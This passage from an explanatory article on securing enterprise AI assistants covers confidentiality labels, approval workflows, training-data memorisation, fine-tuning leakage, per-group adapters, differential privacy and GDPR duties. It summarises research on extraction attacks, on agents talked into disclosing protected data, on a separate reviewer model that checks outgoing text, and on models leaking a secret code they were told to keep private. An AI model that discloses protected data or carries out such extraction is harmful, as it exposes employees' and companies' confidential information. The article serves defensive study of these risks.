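If a tier can only rise, everything eventually becomes restricted, so a company needs a way to lower it. Usually a person reads the text and approves a lower label. For the closure, that person would be the chief operating officer, who owns the memo. The guide for financial firms recommends requiring anyone who lowers a label to give a reason.

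Approval loses its value if people have to give it too often. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, cite Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent, and pay less attention as the requests pile up. FLOWSH is a command line for agents that stores labels with files, keeps them between sessions, and asks for approval only when it can't establish that an action is safe. On office work, an agent using FLOWSH needed about a sixth as many approvals per completed task as a loosely restricted agent that had to ask about everything it couldn't guarantee was safe. However, the agent using FLOWSH completed 7.9 percentage points fewer of the tasks. A company could handle labels the same way, asking the owner only when an answer is about to go to somebody below its tier. Most answers are never passed on, so nobody would have to review them.

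An approval should also apply only to the text that the owner read. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, describe software that ties each approval to one stored text and one use. Any edit the agent makes to an approved summary requires a new approval. Without this rule, the assistant could add the closing date to a harmless paragraph after the chief operating officer had approved it.

The alternative to human review is a fixed transformation, a program that always removes the same things. In an example from Shivakumar and colleagues, a program copies only the approved fields of a confidential report, and the result is labeled public. The program's author decides once what can be released from every report. Shivakumar and colleagues stress that changing a label doesn't remove secret content, so the lower label is right only if the program removes the secrets. They also fix the recipient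 in advance, because a public summary can still go to the wrong person.

This works for records with fields, such as the personnel database, and much less well for prose. A model's summary isn't a fixed transformation, since the model may leave the date out today and include it tomorrow. Even a fixed program needs an owner who has thought about its worst output. A program that reports only how many people on each team will lose their jobs seems harmless until it returns "3 of 3", which identifies everyone on the team. (China's guidance has its own rules for statistics and other derived data.)

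A second model can also act as the reviewer. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, built a system that intercepts every message or file an agent tries to share and, when necessary, has a separate model compare the text with the protected records. The separate model never sees the conversation, so an outsider who has talked the agent into disclosing something can't use the same conversation to persuade the reviewer. In tests with eight kinds of attack, between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items leaked. The agent completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. That leak rate is low enough for much internal material, but a person should still decide about the memo.

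### Sensitive text from public inputs

The join of public labels is always public, but text generated from public inputs may be sensitive. Suppose that, before the memo exists, the chief operating officer asks the assistant to rank the company's plants by how easily it could close them. The assistant uses only published accounts, property records and newspaper reports. Leaking the ranking would do as much harm as leaking the memo, because it would reveal that the company is considering closures.

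Here the sensitive input is the prompt. Denning's model treats a prompt like any other input, so a restricted prompt would make the ranking restricted. But people don't label prompts, and neither does Copilot. Text can also become sensitive when it combines facts that are less sensitive separately, or when the model reproduces something from its training data, which is also unlabeled.

Unlike a scale of tiers, categories allow stricter rules for some combinations of data. Denning notes that a database can control names, salaries and name-salary pairs separately. If "name" and "salary" are two categories, their join is the set of both, and the company can write a stricter rule for that set.

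The join is therefore best used as a minimum:

tier of output = max(join of the inputs, tier of the request, tier that the content itself calls for).

A detector can sometimes supply the last term, though detection in free text has limits. The tier of the request is easier to set. People who work on closures or mergers could use a separate workspace where every conversation and new document starts as restricted. Without one, the ranking would get the company's default label for new documents. The guide for financial firms recommends internal as the default, which would let every employee read the ranking.

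## Does a model trained on classified data need a tier of its own?

Label propagation covers text that enters the prompt, but a model can also draw on text from its training. Suppose the company fine-tunes its self-hosted model (continues training it on a smaller set of documents), and that set includes the closure memo. An employee later asks for a paragraph about the plant for the staff newsletter, and the model writes that the plant closes on 14 March. The prompt was internal and the search returned nothing restricted, so the join of the input labels is internal, and the answer gets that label.

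### Memorisation and extraction

A model has memorised training text if it stores the text in a form it can reproduce. Extraction means getting the model to output that text. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) treat a successful extraction as evidence of memorisation, because a long and distinctive passage can only have come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A failed extraction is much weaker evidence that the text was not memorised, since another prompt might have worked.

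The usual test takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50. In its original form, the model always picks the likeliest next token, so the result is a yes or a no. Chat services usually choose at random among likely tokens, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) therefore measures how probable a reproduction is. The probability *q* that one sample completes the passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

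*q* = ∏ P(token *t*, given everything before it).

A model that gave each of the 50 tokens a probability of 90% would reproduce them all only 0.5% of the time. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if *q* is at least 0.1%, which takes an average of about 87% per token. In *n* samples, the chance of at least one reproduction is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If each sample has a *q* = 0.1% chance of reproducing a passage, about 693 samples give an even chance of obtaining it at least once. A tester who tried only once would almost always miss a passage that a persistent user could obtain.

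Both forms of the test check for exact wording. If the fine-tuned model reveals the secret to an employee by writing that the plant won't be running by Easter, neither form detects it. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* that a model can disclose a document's content in paraphrase without having memorised its text. Extraction rates therefore understate what a model can disclose.

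### From email addresses to whole books

Carlini and colleagues extracted verbatim training text, including contact details, from GPT-2 in 2021. Nasr and colleagues did the same with ChatGPT in 2023. Between those studies, Carlini's group found that memorisation increases with model size, the number of times a text appears in the training data and prompt length.

Such counts need checking against the training data, because a model can generate a fake email address that looks real. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) made this check for GPT-J, an older open model whose training data included emails from the energy company Enron. In replies to 5,000 generic prompts, the model produced an average of 374 different addresses that appear in those emails.

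Cooper and colleagues measured memorisation book by book, across 200 books and 14 open-weight models. Most models had not memorised most books, in whole or in part, so an average over all books would have hidden the exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost entirely, and could reproduce nearly all of the Harry Potter book from its first few words.

Commercial services add safeguards against such copying. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of these services in 2025 and still recovered long passages from each. They recovered 4% of the Harry Potter book from GPT-4.1 and 96% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the lowest and highest amounts, but the settings differed too much to rank the models. Most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. All four models have newer successors.

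A closure memo is far more obscure than Harry Potter, so a general model trained on it only once would probably not reproduce it. Fine-tuning is riskier because the data set is much smaller and the model usually trains on it several times.

### Leaks after fine-tuning

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) controlled the number of copies by planting 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each between one and 50 times, in a fine-tuning set of about 83,000 examples. After training, they gave the model the text before each value and checked whether the value appeared in its output.

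Llama 3.2 1B leaked 16.4% of the values that had five copies in the training data, 64.4% of those with ten and 94.7% of those with twenty. Gemma 2 2B leaked 46.9% at five copies, while Gemma 3 1B leaked almost nothing at ten and 61.7% at fifty. Training went through the data three times, so a model saw a value with five copies 15 times. To rule out that some values were easier to learn, Noor and colleagues also planted the same 50 values at each frequency in Gemma 2's training data. The share that leaked rose from 0% at one copy to 36% at five and 98% at fifty.

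A company secret can easily have ten copies in a training set. The closing date might appear in the memo, five drafts of it, the minutes of three meetings and a dozen emails. Removing the memo would leave the date in all the other documents.

No number of copies is safe in general, though. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) fine-tuned two small models on Enron emails. With only two copies, 37.6% of the target phone numbers were extracted from one model and 60.8% from the other. The models may have learned some of these numbers before fine-tuning. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) warn that a model's original training may have included widely used public data, so that fine-tuning only makes the data easier to recover. *Playing Whack-a-Mole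 with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes this effect in ChatGPT, which produced pieces of New York Times articles after fine-tuning on other data.

Private hospital records avoid that problem. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write follow-up plans, using 26,306 German discharge summaries. Names appeared only in the text the models read, not in the plans they learned to write. In one test, a 1-billion-parameter Llama received the text before each name and the name's first letter. It completed 46 names correctly on average, with large differences between training runs. Without the first letter, it completed about one. Before fine-tuning, the same model completed 25 when given the first letter, although it can't have seen the records, presumably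 because many names are common. Only about 21 of the 46 are therefore evidence of a leak.

In those records, the number of times a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model output it. This need not contradict Noor and colleagues, because the two studies measure different things. More copies of any given string make it more likely to leak, as the test with the same 50 values shows. Differences in leakage between strings also depend on their position and how useful they are for the task. Names in document headers were among the most frequent in the hospital's files, but the model memorised them only when it trained with a much larger learning rate.

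In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the training. Models memorised more when they trained for longer, on fewer records or with a higher learning rate. They also memorised more when the sensitive value, such as a closing date, didn't follow from anything else in the text, because the model could then reduce its error only by storing the value. Ending training as soon as the model stops improving on held-out documents removes much of the memorisation, but it helps least with rare facts in otherwise ordinary text.

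The fine-tuning method also affects how much a model reveals about which records it was trained on. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) compares methods that change the model's parameters with methods that learn only an addition to the prompt. Models tuned with the prompt-based methods revealed less, even when the models were larger, and did the task about as well.

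### Why the label stays behind

A retrieved passage can carry its label in a separate field. Training has no such field. At each step, the software calculates how a small change in every parameter would affect the model's error on a batch of examples, and then adjusts all the parameters at once:

new weights = old weights − *η* × (average gradient over the batch).

The gradient is the list of those effects, and *η* is the learning rate. Each update averages the memo's effects with those of the canteen menus in its batch, and thousands of later steps change the same weights again. No part of the finished model comes from the memo alone, so a restricted label can't be attached to just the memo's part. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it nearly impossible to separate privileged knowledge from general ability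 in the weights without damaging the model.

Tools such as Sightline can't fill the gap, because they trace an answer to parts of the prompt and the memo isn't in the prompt. DLP can't either because, as Bhatt and colleagues note, it can't detect whether an answer derives from a training document that the reader isn't allowed to open.

The file that holds the weights can still have a label, like any other file. The company has three main ways to choose it.

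### The highest tier for the whole model

Under the high-water mark, a model trained on one restricted memo and 5,000 internal documents is restricted. Bhatt and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, state the rule in terms of people instead of tiers: a person may use the model only if that person may read every document in its training set. In symbols,

users of the model = readers(*d*₁) ∩ readers(*d*₂) ∩ … ∩ readers(*dₙ*).

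This is the stricter and better version, since people cleared for one restricted project may not be cleared for another.

The rule is simple to check and requires no assumption about what the model has memorised, but a single document can make the model unavailable to almost everyone. If all 3,000 employees may read the 5,000 internal documents but only nine may read the memo, adding the memo to the training data cuts the permitted users from 3,000 to nine.

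Bhatt and colleagues therefore choose the documents and the users together. If an administrator names the users, the software keeps only the documents that all of them may read. Otherwise it looks for a group of users and a set of documents that every one of them may read, and tries to maximize the number of user-document pairs. There are 15 million pairs without the memo and 45,009 with it, so the software leaves it out. Finding the best combination is computationally hard, but companies tend to reuse a few access lists, and trying each of those usually works well enough. Microsoft uses this approach in Copilot Tuning, which fine-tunes models on customers' documents.

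The method relies on the access lists, so it would treat an overshared draft of the memo as suitable for training the model everybody uses. Correcting the permissions later restricts access to the file but doesn't change a model already trained on it. A company should therefore look for overshared files before it fine-tunes a model.

Tests can't reliably show that a model won't repeat what it was trained on, so they don't justify a lower tier. A model trained on the memo once may never repeat any of it, and a restricted label would then be a form of label creep. But Noor and colleagues checked whether three common measures of memorisation predict which values a model will output, and found that they do so poorly. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, two scored 0.69 and the third 0.54. For a restricted document, it is better to retrain the model without it, just as the safe way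 to lower an answer's label is to rewrite the answer from fewer inputs.

However, the weights and a service built on them can have different tiers. Suppose the company trains a model to sort incoming invoices into ten categories, and the application returns only the category. Clerks can use the application without seeing the training invoices, because the category reveals very little about them. Anyone with a copy of the weights could run the model without this limit on its output, so the weights, their backups and the intermediate versions saved during training should keep the highest tier.

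### One adapter per access group

Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, avoid mixing the data at all. They leave the original model unchanged and train a separate adapter, a small set of extra parameters, for each group of documents with the same readers. For a matrix of weights *W*, the usual kind of adapter adds the product of two thin matrices:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, *A* and *B* together contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in *W*. When somebody sends a request, the surrounding system checks the login and switches on only the adapters for that person's groups. An employee outside the closure project gets a model that was not trained on the memo, so no wording of the request can extract it. Each adapter gets the tier and reader list of the documents it was trained on. When the project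 ends, the company can delete its adapter, which leaves the original model unchanged.

People who belong to several groups are harder to serve. Jayaraman and colleagues tried three approaches: switching on several adapters at once, merging the adapters into one, and training a new adapter on the combined documents. They measured how much better a model answered questions from a person's own groups with the right adapters than with the wrong ones. For Llama 3.1 8B and people in two of ten groups, the gap in exactly correct answers was 20 percentage points with both adapters on, 18 with a merged adapter and 59 with joint training. The first two gaps are small because the adapters interfere with each other and make the answers worse, not because secrets leak.

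Joint training works best but may need an adapter for every combination of groups. With *n* groents there are up to 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, or 1,023 for ten groups. Real companies use far fewer, but Jayaraman and colleagues still report problems with more than a handful of groups, and their method doesn't support deep hierarchies with arbitrary overlaps. If access depended only on the four tiers, the company would need only four adapters, since everyone cleared for one tier could also read the tiers below. Project lists like the memo's don't follow that order, so they can require more adapters.

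*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes a lighter design with two adapters. Requests with the right key go to one adapter, and all others go to a second that resists extraction. The adapters and the switch add at most 1.34% to the model's parameters. But the second adapter only reduces leaks of personal data and doesn't eliminate them, as keeping the data out of its training would.

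### Retrieval instead of training

The third policy keeps restricted documents out of training and fetches them when a permitted reader asks. The policies differ most in what happens after a change:

| Event | Highest tier for the whole model | One adapter per group | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deputy leaves the memo's list | The deputy loses the whole model | The deputy loses one adapter | The search stops returning the memo after the next index update |
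| The company has to delete the memo | Train the model again | Train or delete one adapter | Delete the file and its passages |
| The chief operating officer needs closure and merger papers together | Allowed only with access to all the training documents | May need a further adapter | The search returns both |
| The company announces the closure | The tier stays if other restricted documents are in the model | The same, for one adapter | The owner changes the memo's label |

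Bhatt and colleagues argue that fine-tuning embeds a company's specialist knowledge better than retrieval does, and makes requests cheaper by shortening the prompt. These are good reasons to fine-tune on house style, product names and templates. They apply much less to the memo, whose value is in a few facts that a search can find and that will be out of date in months.

The company in the example should therefore fine-tune its general model only on documents that every intended user may read, and use retrieval for the rest. An adapter makes sense for a large, stable group with its own way of writing, such as the legal department. Restricted material should stay out of both the general model and the adapter. Selecting training files by access list is safer than relying on DLP to find restricted content in them.

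### Removing duplicates, filtering answers and unlearning

Some measures make a leak less likely without separating the data, but they don't justify a lower tier for a model trained on the memo.

Removing duplicates before training reduces the repetition that made values leak in Noor and colleagues' experiment. But the software finds repeated strings, so it would delete a second copy of the memo and keep twelve emails that give the date in different words. Scrubbing names and numbers also leaves some sensitive data behind, as *CTIGuardian* (2025) notes, and it wouldn't remove a sentence about closing the plant.

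An output filter checks each answer before the user sees it. It can block a verbatim paragraph of the memo if the company has stored a fingerprint of the memo. It misses paraphrases, as ordinary DLP does, and it gives no protection if someone copies the weights and runs the model elsewhere.

Unlearning is meant to change a trained model so that it no longer produces particular information. Szep and colleagues tested one method that lowers the probability of sensitive words. They applied it to a fifth of the names in the hospital records and checked whether the effect spread to other names. For those other names, correct completions fell from 46 to 29 in the 1-billion-parameter Llama but rose from 48 to 51 in an 8-billion-parameter version. The experiment doesn't show how well the method removes the names it targets, but a company relying on targeted removal would have to list every sensitive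 fact.

The same study also trained models to prefer text with the names masked, which cut the larger model's completions from 48 to 3. Some of that drop is probably a habit of withholding names, since the original model completed 83 without having seen any of the records. That habit is useful in an assistant, but the information may still be in the weights.

Szep and colleagues conclude that even the best methods cut direct memorisation by only about 40%, which fits the fall in the smaller model's score from 46 to 27 under differential privacy. But the untrained model scored 25, which suggests that differential privacy removed nearly all of the increase caused by training.

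Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' method, TRAP, works during training and doesn't need a list of secrets. They split the documents into two halves and train a reference model on one. While the main model trains on the other half, the software compares the two models' probabilities for each token:

advantage = log P(token, main model) − log P(token, reference model).

Training penalises the main model's advantage over the reference when it exceeds a threshold *ε*. General knowledge raises the probability in both models and cancels out, while a fact from a single record raises it in only one. A string of *L* tokens that all stay under the threshold can be at most e^(*Lε*) times as probable in the main model as in the reference. In tests on student essays and clinical cases, this brought memorisation close to that of an untrained model with little loss of usefulness. But the split has to keep each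 secret in one half. If emails about the closure are in both, the reference learns the date too and the penalty never applies.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only one of these measures with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any single unit of data can affect the result of training. A training procedure *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for any two data sets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one unit and for any set *S* of possible models,

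P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*.

A smaller *ε* gives stronger protection, and *δ* is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails. To enforce the limit, the software calculates each example's gradient separately, shrinks any that are too large (clipping), and adds random noise to the total.

Ignoring *δ*, *ε* limits how much studying the model can change someone's belief that a certain passage was in the training data. It can multiply the odds by at most e^*ε*. A belief of 1% can rise to at most 7% with *ε* = 2, 60% with *ε* = 5, and 97% with *ε* = 8. These are worst cases, and known attacks usually achieve much less.

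Google trained *VaultGemma* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters, entirely with differential privacy. Its privacy guarantee has *ε* ≤ 2 and *δ* ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. In a test with about a million training passages, Google detected no memorisation in VaultGemma but found some in every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy.

VaultGemma's unit of protection is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and its guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate units. For *k* units, the limit on the odds grows to e^(*kε*). VaultGemma's training could include one document up to seven times, which with *ε* = 2 gives e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. A limit that high guarantees almost no protection. Company secrets raise the same problem because they are usually spread over many related files. Bhatt and colleagues reject differential privacy for access control partly for this reason, since protecting whole groups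 of documents would require so much noise that the model would be useless.

VaultGemma also gives worse answers. It scored 11% on a trivia test, against 40% for Gemma 3 1B. Its developers compare its overall usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that, on average, 39.5% of VaultGemma's statements on science topics were accurate, against 50.4% for Gemma 3.

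The guarantee also does not extend to later training. After Noor and colleagues gave VaultGemma ordinary fine-tuning, the model output 45.8% of the values with fifty copies. They also fine-tuned all four models with clipping alone and with differential privacy at *ε* = 5. The last column gives accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

| Model | Copies at which half the values leaked, ordinary training | Clipping only | Differential privacy | Accuracy, ordinary → private |
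|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 50 | Never | 78.8% → 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 20 | Never | 86.5% → 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 50 | Never | 74.6% → 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | Never | Never | Never | 54.1% → 32.4% |

With differential privacy, none of 9,600 attempts recovered a value, even at fifty copies. The formal guarantee doesn't explain this result, because at *ε* = 5 it allows probabilities to differ by a factor of e²⁵⁰ for fifty copies. The noise evidently protects better in practice than the guarantee requires, at least against these attacks and for models of this size. But it also greatly reduced performance, leaving VaultGemma no better than guessing among the test's three possible answers. The size of the loss depends on the task, and in Szep and colleagues' follow-up plans the score fell only from 0.72 to 0.70.

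Differential privacy therefore suits data in which each person contributes one record and no single record matters to the task, such as 50,000 customer complaints used to train a model that sorts them. It doesn't suit a handful of documents that all describe one secret.

### Training on prompts and merely sending them

Answering a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, although people often say that a chatbot "learns" whatever they type. If the manager pastes the memo into a chatbot, the copies are in logs and conversation histories, and deleting them ends the exposure. Until then, the main dangers are staff access, theft and court orders.

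If the provider later trains a model on the conversation, deleting the log doesn't remove what the model learned from it, and any user of that model could see it. Business services don't train on customers' text by default, so this risk mostly applies to personal accounts.

Furukawa and Oprea tested what such training can reveal. They took medical and legal questions from Reddit, added invented personal details and follow-up requests such as drafting an email, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the conversations. They then simulated an attacker who knew only a person's name and could see the probabilities the model gave to each token. For the medical conversations, the attacker's first 50 guesses included the right city in 15.7% of attempts, the right email address in 15.9% and the right date of birth in 0.2%. Email addresses often contain the person's name, so some of those correct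 guesses may have depended little on the training. An attacker who knew more about the person generally did better.

The experiment is closer to a company fine-tuning a model on its own support chats than to a provider training a general model on a vast collection of text. One pasted memo would probably have little effect on the provider's model. But the employer can't test this or undo the training if the guess is wrong, which is reason enough to keep confidential text out of accounts that allow training.

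Data sent to a model but not used to train it can still affect what the model discloses in the same conversation. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), models received a secret code with instructions to keep it private and respond normally to other requests. A separate program could infer something about the code from the replies of several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. This leak reaches only people who see those replies, and the company can prevent it by leaving the secret out of the prompt.

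The company may also want to train on its own prompt logs, which record what employees ask and which answers they accept. A model trained on a restricted log would be restricted too. The company can exclude conversations in which the application retrieved restricted documents, because the application records which files it opened and their labels. That record doesn't show whether somebody pasted or typed the same information into a conversation, so the company should also exclude all conversations by people who work on the closure.

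## What does the GDPR add that tiers do not capture?

Leaving the closure out of the training set protects the company's secret, but the remaining prompt logs are still full of facts about employees and customers. In the European Union those people have rights of their own under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Secrecy is not part of the definition, so personal data turns up in every tier:

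| Item | Tier | Personal data | Special category, such as health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page with names and photos of staff | Public | Yes | Usually not |
| Email saying that a colleague is on sick leave | Internal | Yes | Yes |
| Closure memo | Restricted | Yes, the 40 names | Not unless it mentions, say, trade union membership |
| Chip design | Restricted | Perhaps the engineer's name in the file's properties | No |

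The GDPR hardly applies to the chip design, even though losing it could ruin the company. It does apply when a manager pastes the staff page into an assistant and asks which people on it look close to retirement. Leaking that page would do no harm, but the manager is processing personal data and needs a lawful basis for doing so.

A "personal data" category alongside the tier would help the company find such files, but it wouldn't determine what the company may do with them, because the legal duties also depend on why and for how long it uses the data.

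### A prompt about a colleague's illness

Suppose a team leader types this into the company's assistant: "Jana Novak is off sick with depression until 15 January. Write a note to the team about her absence and suggest who could take her shifts." The company would probably put this prompt in its internal tier because a leak would do the company only slight damage, even though it could harm Jana much more.

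The company first needs a legal basis. The GDPR lists six, including consent, a contract, a legal duty and legitimate interests. Consent is weak at work because an employee can't easily refuse her employer. The most likely basis for planning shifts is legitimate interests. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the national authorities, breaks this basis into three steps. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The processing must be necessary, with no less intrusive way to achieve the aim. The person's own interests must not outweigh the interest being pursued. Covering Jana's shifts easily passes the first step, but naming her illness fails the second because nobody needs the diagnosis to fill a rota.

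The diagnosis also falls under Article 9, which separately forbids processing special categories of data, such as health, religion, ethnic origin and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Employment law provides one exception, which lets a payroll clerk record sick leave. That exception would be hard to apply to an informal note for the team.

Deleting the word "depression" from a prompt may not remove all the health data. In the *Lindqvist* case of 2003, the EU's Court of Justice held that a Swedish church volunteer's web page contained health data because it mentioned that a colleague had hurt her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds. In 2022 the Court extended the protection to facts that let someone infer special category data, in a case where publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation. A prompt saying that Jana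 "can't lift anything for her first month back" therefore probably contains health data too, but a DLP rule that looks for the names of illnesses would miss it.

The GDPR also has a kind of high-water mark. The EDPB cites a 2023 judgment against Meta on data sets that mix sensitive and ordinary items. If an organisation collects such a set in bulk and can't separate the items at the time of collection, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data, unless an exception applies. An indexer that copies entire mailboxes for an assistant comes close to this. Moving the mailboxes to a higher tier wouldn't solve the problem, because the company would still need an exception or a way to keep out sensitive items such as sick notes.

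The prompt itself is easy to fix. The GDPR requires data minimisation, which means using only the personal data that the purpose needs. The assistant can do this task just as well with less personal data, so the team leader could write, "One person is away until 15 January. Write a note to the team and suggest who could take these shifts," and add Jana's name to the note by hand.

Purpose limitation is harder for a tier system to enforce, because a restricted label limits who may open a prompt log but not what they may use it for. The team leader learned of the illness to organise the work. If the company later uses the log to fine-tune an assistant, or to study which teams have the most sickness, that is a new purpose, and the company must show that it is compatible with the old one or find another legal basis.

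### What the destination changes

A model provider normally acts as the company's processor, meaning it handles the data only on the company's instructions. The GDPR requires a contract that says so and covers confidentiality, security, subcontractors and deletion. A provider that trains on the prompt for its own purposes is no longer just a processor. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Checklist for the use of LLM-based chatbots* (2023) warned that training on inputs puts business secrets and personal data at risk. An employee's personal account lacks the contract, so switching off training there doesn't make the prompt about Jana acceptable. Zero retention doesn't replace the contract either, because the provider still processes the text, even if only for half a second.

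Sending personal data outside the European Economic Area (EEA) needs a further justification, such as standard contractual clauses approved by the European Commission or a Commission decision that the other country protects data adequately. A contract that fixes only the storage region can still allow such transfers. If the provider stores prompts in the EEA but runs the model outside it, every prompt is a transfer, and so is any access to the logs by support staff outside the EEA. For the United States, the Commission adopted an adequacy decision in 2023 that covers companies that certify they follow certain rules. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the decision in September 2025, and an appeal followed.

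Security duties apply to personal data in any tier. If the team leader pastes the prompt into a personal account, the company may have a data breach. If so, it has 72 hours from learning of the breach to notify the authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put Jana at risk. A security team that sorts incidents by tier would give this one a low priority.

Jana can also ask the company for a copy of the data it holds about her, and the company normally has one month to answer. The copy must include prompts and answers about her, even those that misspell her name or call her "our night-shift welder". She can ask for erasure too, although the company may keep what it needs for legal claims. These requests are very hard to fulfil if nobody can search the logs by person, but making the logs searchable also makes snooping easier. Keeping logs for a shorter time reduces both problems.

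### DLP as monitoring of employees

DLP scans what employees write, so it also needs a legal basis. The EDPB cites improving threat detection in an information system as an example of a legitimate interest for using an AI model. That covers the first of the three steps in the legitimate interest test, but the employer still has to show that its monitoring is necessary and proportionate.

The EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, discussed DLP for outgoing email in its 2017 opinion on data processing at work. It was concerned that false alarms lead security staff to open lawful messages, some of them private. It recommended telling employees what rules the software follows and warning the sender before a flagged message leaves, so that the sender can cancel it. This advice is more pressing for prompts because, with thousands of false alarms a day, an analyst who opened each one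 would read a great deal about colleagues' health, money and marriages.

An employer that forbids private use still faces limits on monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of an employee whose company had read messages on his work account, including intimate ones to his fiancée. It found a violation of his right to private life because the Romanian courts had not properly examined whether the employer had told him beforehand how far the monitoring would go, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

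National employment law adds further requirements. In Germany, a works council has a say over technical systems that can monitor staff. A Hamburg labour court held in January 2024 that a works council couldn't stop employees from using ChatGPT through their own accounts, partly because the employer couldn't see what they did there. A DLP product that logs prompts does let the employer see what employees do, so the employer should expect to negotiate with the works council before switching it on.

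If the detector tags a prompt "health" and stores the tag beside the employee's name, a reader of the log could infer that the employee asked about an illness, possibly their own. The tag itself may then be special-category data. In ordinary cases, the company can avoid this by showing the employee a warning on screen and storing no record. For repeated or large transfers, it could store more and have two people approve any reading of the text.

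### Pseudonymised prompts after *EDPS v SRB*

Lawyers long disputed whether a provider receives personal data when a gateway has pseudonymised the prompt. The Court of Justice partly answered this question in September 2025.

The case began when the Spanish bank Banco Popular collapsed in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the audit firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form. Several people complained that the SRB had never told them about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's institutions, agreed with them. A lower court annulled the EDPS's decision, but the Court of Justice set that judgment aside and sent the case back.

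According to the press release on the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), pseudonymised data is not personal data "in all cases and for every person". It may be anonymous for a recipient who cannot identify anyone from it. The recipient in this case was Deloitte, and Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) notes the condition in paragraph 77 that Deloitte must not be able to reverse the pseudonymisation. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) still had to name Deloitte as a recipient, even if Deloitte could not identify anyone, because the SRB's duty to inform people arose when it collected their comments, and it could identify who wrote them. The judgment concerns the data protection law for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*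 notes that the GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymisation the same way.

Suppose the gateway replaces "Jana Novak" with "Petra Lang". For the company, which holds the key, the prompt is still health data about Jana. The company needs the same legal basis as before and must tell employees that their data may go to the provider. For the provider, the prompt might not be personal data if it has no reasonable way of finding out who Petra is.

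That proviso is hard to meet with free text. The test covers all means of identification that somebody is reasonably likely to use, taking their cost into account, and agents with web search have made it cheap to identify people from a few details in a text. Detectors also miss names. Deloitte received comments that the SRB had filtered and coded for one project, while a gateway handles thousands of unpredictable prompts a day. Dropping the processor contract on the assumption that every prompt is anonymous would be rash.

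The Court also held that a personal opinion relates to the person who holds it, without any need to examine its content, purpose or effects. Prompts contain many opinions. If the team leader adds, "I suspect Jana is exaggerating," the sentence is personal data about both Jana and the team leader, and either may ask for it. A prompt log is therefore personal data about the employees who wrote the prompts, even if the prompts mention nobody else.

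### Does a model contain personal data?

If the company fine-tunes its self-hosted model on personnel emails, Jana might ask the company to remove her data from the model too. European authorities have disagreed about whether a model trained on personal data contains any of that data.

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that a language model stores no personal data. A model processes text as tokens, so a name such as Mia Müller becomes the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training stores only how such fragments tend to follow one another. The Court of Justice has treated IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because they point to a particular person or that person's property. The Hamburg authority finds no such link in the fragments or in the numbers that relate them. It cites the Danish authority's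 comparison of a model to a statistical report, which is not personal data even if it was compiled from personal data.

The Hamburg authority acknowledges that fine-tuned models sometimes reproduce training data, but argues that extraction usually takes a deliberate attack, which requires expertise, money and access to the original training data to check the results. Under the law, means of identification do not count if they are illegal or take disproportionate effort, and such attacks may be both.

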